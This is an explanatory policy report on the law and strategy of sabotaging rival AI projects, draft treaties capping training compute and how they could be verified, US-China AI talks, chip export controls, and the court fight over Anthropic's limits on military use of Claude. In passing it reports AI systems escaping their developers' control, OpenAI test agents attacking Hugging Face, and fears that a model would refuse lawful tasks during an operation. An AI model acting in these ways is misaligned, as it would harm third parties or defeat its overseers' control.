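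Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law concentrates on how wars start and are fought, and neglects the peacetime preparations that shape future wars. That neglect helps explain why a state has so few lawful ways to respond to a rival's AI project. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would let AI-controlled machines authorise self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position they admit is provocative. Combined with MAIM, their proposal could leave software to estimate p, the most important number in the model and the one with the least evidence.

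A government that calls its sabotage self-defence would also have to report it to the Security Council, which is a problem if it wants to keep the operation secret. The International Court of Justice said in 1986 that failing to report may suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A state that cannot claim self-defence may still be able to take countermeasures when another state breaches its obligations. Countermeasures must avoid force, be proportionate, and aim to make the other state comply. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) explains that cyber operations made countermeasures an important subject because these measures seemed to give victims a legal basis for hacking back.

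MAIM is hard to justify legally because the target has usually done nothing unlawful. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limit. Corn and Jensen reach a similar conclusion about AI, and add that research and development would not normally breach the rule against intervention. The position would change if the target had stolen the technology by unlawful means or broken a treaty that limited AI development.

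Buchan's *Non-Forcible Measures and the Law of Self-Defence* argues that self-defence can also justify acts that involve no force. On his view, a country under attack could disrupt the attacker's AI systems without satisfying the rules on countermeasures. But there must still be an armed attack, so the argument would not help a government that only feared one.

The best remaining argument may be necessity. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Because the danger does not have to come from an unlawful act or an armed attack, a government could invoke necessity if it feared that a foreign laboratory was about to lose control of a superintelligent system.

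Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would not cover a missile strike. A state invoking it must also avoid seriously harming another state's essential interests. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that necessity justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube, because the environmental dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain. The court also said that a distant danger could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Estimates of the danger from superintelligence vary too widely to meet that standard today, but strong evidence that a particular system was escaping its developers' control might meet it.

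The Security Council could authorise an attack without relying on any of these arguments. Since the United States and China can each veto its decisions, it is unlikely ever to authorise one against either of them.

### Red lines and visibility

MAIM would also have to work as a strategy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. A country could advance in small steps, none of which seemed serious enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a clearer red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

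MIRI answers that this would be about the last possible moment to react, and that developers approach it gradually as AI takes over more of their work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stage to take months or years, long enough to interrupt it. They also say threats can deter without precise limits. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid. But unlike a national blackout, which everyone would notice, automated research inside a data centre might look much like ordinary work.

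Governments may also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives a hypothetical example in which American spies notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips. They conclude that it is racing ahead, but it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Governments could just as easily underestimate a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a powerful model built with far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors used. The model relied on improved algorithms, which counting chips would not have revealed.

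Arnold fears that uncertainty would push both sides to attack early, because each has a reason to strike first if it thinks the other will strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race to build superintelligence, which would frighten rivals whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger by discussing red lines and inspecting each other's data centres.

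MIRI finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but is supposed to use the threat to obtain inspections. Ordinary espionage could provide the initial information. But every report handed to an inspector would also help the other side choose targets, so a government that took the threat seriously would have another reason to hide its work.

### Dispersed computing and escalation

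Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to attack because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, give off a lot of heat and would be hard to bury. Wildeford and Delaney reply that developers could spread training across many sites, rebuild what they lose, or put a military project underground. MIRI estimates that the Stuxnet cyberattack probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and thinks that data centres with different hardware and different owners would be harder to disable all at once.

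MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which people play the governments of the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other in secret, but this only slowed them down. In the games MIRI's writer had seen, neither sabotage nor even physical strikes stopped AI development. These games are a small sample, and their outcomes depend on what the players and referees believe, so they are better evidence of expert opinion than of the effects of real attacks.

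Sabotage may also backfire. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined nuclear weapons programme. A country whose main data centre had been bombed might similarly move its AI research to places that inspectors and spies could not find.

If AI projects become harder to sabotage by stealth, the remaining threats are more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM might then depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would carry out such threats. The 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack.

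Rehman and colleagues add that a country may have little reason to stop voluntarily, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful even if it did not stop the race. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn what it intended. These benefits are real but smaller than those of deterrence, and they may not justify risking a war between nuclear powers.

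Some RAND analysts propose reducing the fear that drives states to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's laboratory. In the model, resilience lowers L, and halving L from 1,000 to 500 would raise the break-even point from 14% to 28%. A country can strengthen its own networks and protect its nuclear forces without having to show that an attack is imminent or win a Security Council vote.

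## Draft treaties to limit advanced AI

Sabotaging a foreign AI project is hard to justify in law partly because no state has promised not to build superintelligence. A treaty could create that promise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles would stop the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The researchers admit that the political will for it does not exist, but the draft's limits, inspections and penalties are specific enough for critics to examine whether such a treaty would work.

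### What the MIRI draft would ban

Article I forbids countries to develop superintelligence or let anyone on their territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished system against that definition, so the practical limits apply earlier, to training. Training adjusts a model's internal settings until it performs well, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations.

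- Training with fewer than 10²² operations needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training in advance and check that the code uses only permitted techniques.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
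- For models that existed before the treaty, further training is illegal above 10²³ operations.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ to train. The draft would let people keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous. They compare the limit to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made countries scrap warships they had already built.

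The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Inspectors would monitor the facilities continuously and track new chips from the factory. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

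The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. Other countries could join, but the Council could amend the treaty without their agreement.

### A less restrictive treaty

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would let developers train models above a computing threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

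The MIRI draft would keep large-scale training illegal until researchers have shown how to do it safely, while the milder treaty would let it continue unless auditors find a danger. If sceptics of catastrophic risk are right, the milder treaty would give up far less. But the auditors would have to recognise a danger in time, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

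The MIRI researchers also describe a gradual path to their treaty. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before very large training runs. Binding limits would come later, along with tests of the methods for checking them.

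### What an inspector would count

An inspector cannot watch individual operations but can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the time they run. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 40% of an H100's rated maximum. The time it needs for 10²⁵ operations is

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

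The same calculation gives the time that other data centres would need.

| Chips | Time for 10²² operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

The first row shows why the draft does not restrict groups of 16 chips. The last row shows that the owner of a very large data centre could exceed the strictest limit in a working day, so occasional inspections would not be enough.

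Counting chips is not enough either, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions for users of an old one. Suppose the owner of the 10,000 chips claims to use them only to answer questions. If inspectors could not account for 10% of the chips' work over a year, the owner could have used it for a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. To rule out a run above 10²⁴, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.8% of the work. A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than ordinary use because training currently moves much more data between chips.

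### Why a computing limit weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10,000 chips 29 days to train could be trained in the same time with about 1,100 chips after two years, 120 after four and 14 after six. Fourteen chips would be too few to require registration under the draft.

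For this reason the draft bans research into better training methods and more efficient chips. This ban is also the hardest part to check, because a researcher can work out a new method on paper. Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they work and rely on whistleblowers. Member states would offer the whistleblowers asylum. The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Millions of other people have at least basic AI skills.

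Developers can also spread training across many small sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 machines across three continents, with eight H100 chips in each. No single machine would have needed registration under the draft, but together they performed roughly 6 × 10²² operations, enough to require approval from inspectors. The draft treats chips that work together as one group wherever they are, so its rules would clearly cover this case, but inspectors would first have to discover that the machines were connected.

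Limits on training do not cover what people do with a finished model, such as letting it work longer on each problem, running thousands of copies or giving it better tools. OpenAI was testing agents, not training them, when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, but models have improved considerably since. If that judgement no longer holds, a treaty would also have to restrict use, which would mean more intrusive inspections.

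### How much inspectors can safely see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why intrusive inspections are hard to negotiate. Two rivals would both save money by building fewer weapons, but neither will cut back unless it can check on the other. Inspections that reveal enough to expose cheating may also help an attacker, for example by showing where weapons are and how well they work. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection can expose cheating without revealing too much, and otherwise both sides keep arming.

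One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had to establish that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, but their findings could also help his enemies. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq after it obstructed the inspectors. Newspapers soon reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for enforcing their treaty, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors could see the bombing as a reason to refuse.

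An inspector in an AI data centre could learn where to aim a missile and might also steal the model. The MIRI draft deliberately makes an attack easier by gathering chips into fewer places, partly so that other countries could disable them if the owner broke the treaty. To reduce the risk of theft, it requires supervision of inspectors' access to code and data and forbids them to take data away. It also allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, but a government that wanted to hide a forbidden project would probably choose one of them.

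Technology can sometimes ease this trade-off. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on a device that would measure a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only whether it had passed or failed. An equivalent for AI would confirm that a data centre had stayed within the limits without revealing its models.

### Which checks researchers have tested

Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheater who evades one check might still be caught by another. But Baker and colleagues warn that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to break it. Scher and colleagues expect secure chip features to take another two to five years, and would station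 inspectors at data centres until then.

A data centre could also record its work so that inspectors can repeat a random sample of it. If 1% of the records were false, repeating 300 of them would expose at least one with a probability of about 95%. But a model can give slightly different results on different chips, so an honest operator might appear to be cheating. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested a way to allow for these differences. From a few hundred words of output, they could detect almost perfectly when someone had substituted a compressed version of a model.

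By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that can show which country a chip is in. Customers choose whether to install it, so it will not expose an owner who wants to hide chips. Neither of these trials involved a government checking a rival's computers. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for examining a model's inner workings cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### Nuclear lessons and the atomic agency

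Matthijs Maas's *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) draws three lessons for military AI. The first is that shared rules and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The second is that organised groups of experts can start the process of arms control. American and Soviet scientists did this when they persuaded their governments that missile defences would make both sides less safe.

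His third, less encouraging lesson is that complex systems have accidents even when everyone follows the rules, so a promise of human control will not prevent them all. A treaty on computing would not either, since inspectors could confirm that a military model was small enough to be legal without showing that it was safe.

Drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, software needs less physical infrastructure than warheads, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The START I treaty on nuclear forces took nine years of intermittent talks. If AI methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting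 with confidence-building measures.

Proposals for an international AI authority often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency's use of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world shows that continuous monitoring is practical. But its inspectors account for physical material, and treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Chips resemble plutonium in being scarce and countable, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

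The IAEA also does most of its inspections in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty would have to constrain the two leading powers first, so arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better model for that part.

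The agency's history also shows the danger of using technology as a reward. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 to share nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but some of the knowledge countries gained went into weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The MIRI draft offers members access to chips, so a country might join, build up its industry and leave. Scher and colleagues therefore require the Executive Council to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment.

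### Joining, leaving and enforcing a treaty

A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes part of a treaty when it joins. The MIRI draft has no article on reservations, so the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would allow any that are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A government could accept everything except inspections of its military data centres and claim that this reservation was compatible. Other members could object, but the draft does not send such disputes to a court.

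Banning reservations would help but might not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, but the law the US Congress passed in 1998 to implement it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

The draft also does not say how many states must ratify it before it takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every state that negotiated the treaty would have to consent first, so a delay in one parliament could delay the treaty for every state.

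A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. This wording is common in arms control, but the draft adds that the member must first surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions did not end its nuclear program. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Each would then have to trust the other not to use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

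If a country broke the rules, members would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage or military attack, and members promise not to retaliate. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined, so the draft could not make an attack on such a state lawful. If the target were a member, the attackers could argue that it had consented in advance. But the draft leaves a country open to attack even after it withdraws, when its consent would presumably have ended. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

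A US president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called for a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA, but the House does not vote on treaties.

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement. But a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Congress approved the 1972 limits on missile launchers by ordinary majorities in both houses. It is unclear whether the law would cover privately owned chips. A president could also make a non-binding political promise, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but Donald Trump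 abandoned that deal three years later.

Congress would probably still have to pass a law to make American companies comply. The research ban could then face a challenge under the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

### Whether China would cheat

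Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that a treaty would constrain only the side that honored it. American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party could tell Chinese companies to ignore the treaty. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They compare the risk of Chinese noncompliance to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

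Dodge and Hochberg also think inspections are almost impossible, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument. The argument is a good objection to inspecting what a model is for, but the MIRI draft mostly avoids that question by limiting how much computing goes into training.

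The Soviet record also suggests that cheating is easier to deal with when rivals can see it. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences and agreed to dismantle the installation. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspectors, lasted much longer.

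How well this reply works for AI depends on the size of the hidden project. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100 chips but are unsure about those with 1,000, which could exceed the strictest limit in 29 days (see the earlier table). The draft also has a serious gap, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it.

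Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, software, cloud computing and skilled workers. That policy also requires the United States to know where chips are and who is using them, so Dodge and Hochberg cannot reject a treaty simply because chips are hard to track. But failing to track some chips would probably harm the United States less under export controls than under a treaty. If China obtained a few thousand chips despite export controls, American companies would still have many more. Under a treaty, China might be the only country still advancing if it secretly used that many.

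### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the plan in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is scheduled "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

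In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, added no limits on training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, AsiaOne reports.

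The incident channel belongs to the second stage of the MIRI researchers' gradual path, so the two governments have started with one of the easier steps. They could add a duty to notify like the one in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Without such a duty, a channel depends on goodwill. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

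Trump also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary. It is not a treaty, and China cannot rely on it. American consumer law might give it some force, because regulators can act against companies that mislead the public about their practices. The auditors could also give Washington better information to share through the incident channel.

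### Chip export controls

The United States can restrict exports without China's agreement. It bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

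In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on such remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring the controls on renting computing power closer to those on shipping chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or certain other countries. The requirement also covers chips already in a foreign data centre if the owner later starts renting them out in this way.

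The set amount equals about 758 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a Chinese company that rented slightly less than that could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. The American rule would therefore allow training that the MIRI draft bans. The rule is meant to keep China behind, while the treaty would stop everyone.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had said providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill that would give it authority to regulate that service, which suggests it doubted that it already had this authority. The House has passed the bill. Senators have proposed requiring the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access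 to American AI* (2026). A tracking system built for export controls could later help treaty inspectors.

Export controls could also make a treaty harder to verify. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they may buy under licence because China was building its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. The MIRI plan depends on a narrow supply chain, in which one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control of key technologies could last another five to ten years. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, treaty inspectors would need access to its factories as well as its data centres.

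## The court fight over limits on military use of Claude

A company that supplies an AI model can limit its military use by contract straight away, whereas a treaty could take years to negotiate. Anthropic put such limits in its contract with the US military. When it refused to remove two of them in early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was legal.

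### How a contract dispute became a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

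That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, which would let him compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

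At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designations, under two laws, on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying them and was also negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

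Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It needed both because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under the newer of the two laws.

### Each side's best case

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought Claude might do it too well, since AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported him on this point in a court brief (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

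The Pentagon, by contrast, feared that Claude would refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, an officer facing an attack might have to wait for Anthropic's permission.

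An invented example shows that both fears can come from the same weakness. Suppose that a model makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and staff give it 2,000 tasks during an operation. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

An officer knows at once when a model wrongly refuses a request and can turn to another tool if there is one, whereas nobody may notice an autonomous attack on the wrong people until they are dead. The Pentagon's fear of refusals is therefore a good reason to test models thoroughly and keep a backup. It is a weaker reason to remove a contractual ban, because a contract does not change how often the model refuses.

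The Pentagon's fear rested mainly on two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the commercial version, which has stricter safeguards than the one Anthropic makes for national security work. In the second incident, Michael wrote, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the US one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to that use of Claude.

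Neither incident shows that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. But a commander may reasonably worry about a supplier that asks questions about a secret operation, even if it does nothing more.

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin struck down the designation under the older law on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

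| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Must they have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
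| Could it give notice after acting? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin held that the 2010 law concerns covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so they had nothing to do with sabotage. She also found that the Pentagon had abandoned its main technical claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access it, change it, switch it off or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

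Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. In his view, if the training makes Claude refuse certain tasks, Anthropic has "manipulated" the product in a way that denies the Pentagon some of its functions. This argument did not require him to show that Anthropic was likely to do anything in secret. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference under the 2018 law.

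Henderson replied that a general word at the end of a list should be read in light of the words before it. Since the list begins with sabotage and malicious additions, she thought "manipulate" must also mean something deliberately subversive. A broader reading could cover almost every software company, because nearly all of them decide what their products will refuse to do. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests it did not require malice for every item.

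The two courts can both be right about motive, since the laws use different words. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the appeals judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. (FASCSA is the 2018 law.)

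Their disagreement about free speech is harder to explain by the wording of the laws. A company that claims retaliation must show that its protected speech caused the government to act against it. Lin relied on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also cited the timing of the ban, one day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance." The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

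This is partly because Lin reviewed more than a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also considered Trump's order, which covered agencies that have no role in national security, and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which the government conceded he had no legal authority to impose. Both measures are easier to explain as punishment than as protection against a faulty model.

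But the government's arguments are hard to reconcile. Signing the Pentagon's version of the contract would have removed any danger posed by restrictions on Claude, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from secretly corrupting the model. If sabotage was the danger, it is hard to see why Michael was still trying to make a deal. Lin noticed this problem, and she also found it odd that officials had been discussing wider government use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, since April. The Mythos discussions are weaker evidence of bad faith, because an official could trust a model to find software flaws and still not want it used in weapons.

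The judges also differed on how far to defer to the Pentagon. In April, during the war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply in wartime.

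### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet ruled on the request, and the losing side could later ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

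For now, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but its reach is uncertain. According to Steptoe, by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

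### What "any lawful use" would allow

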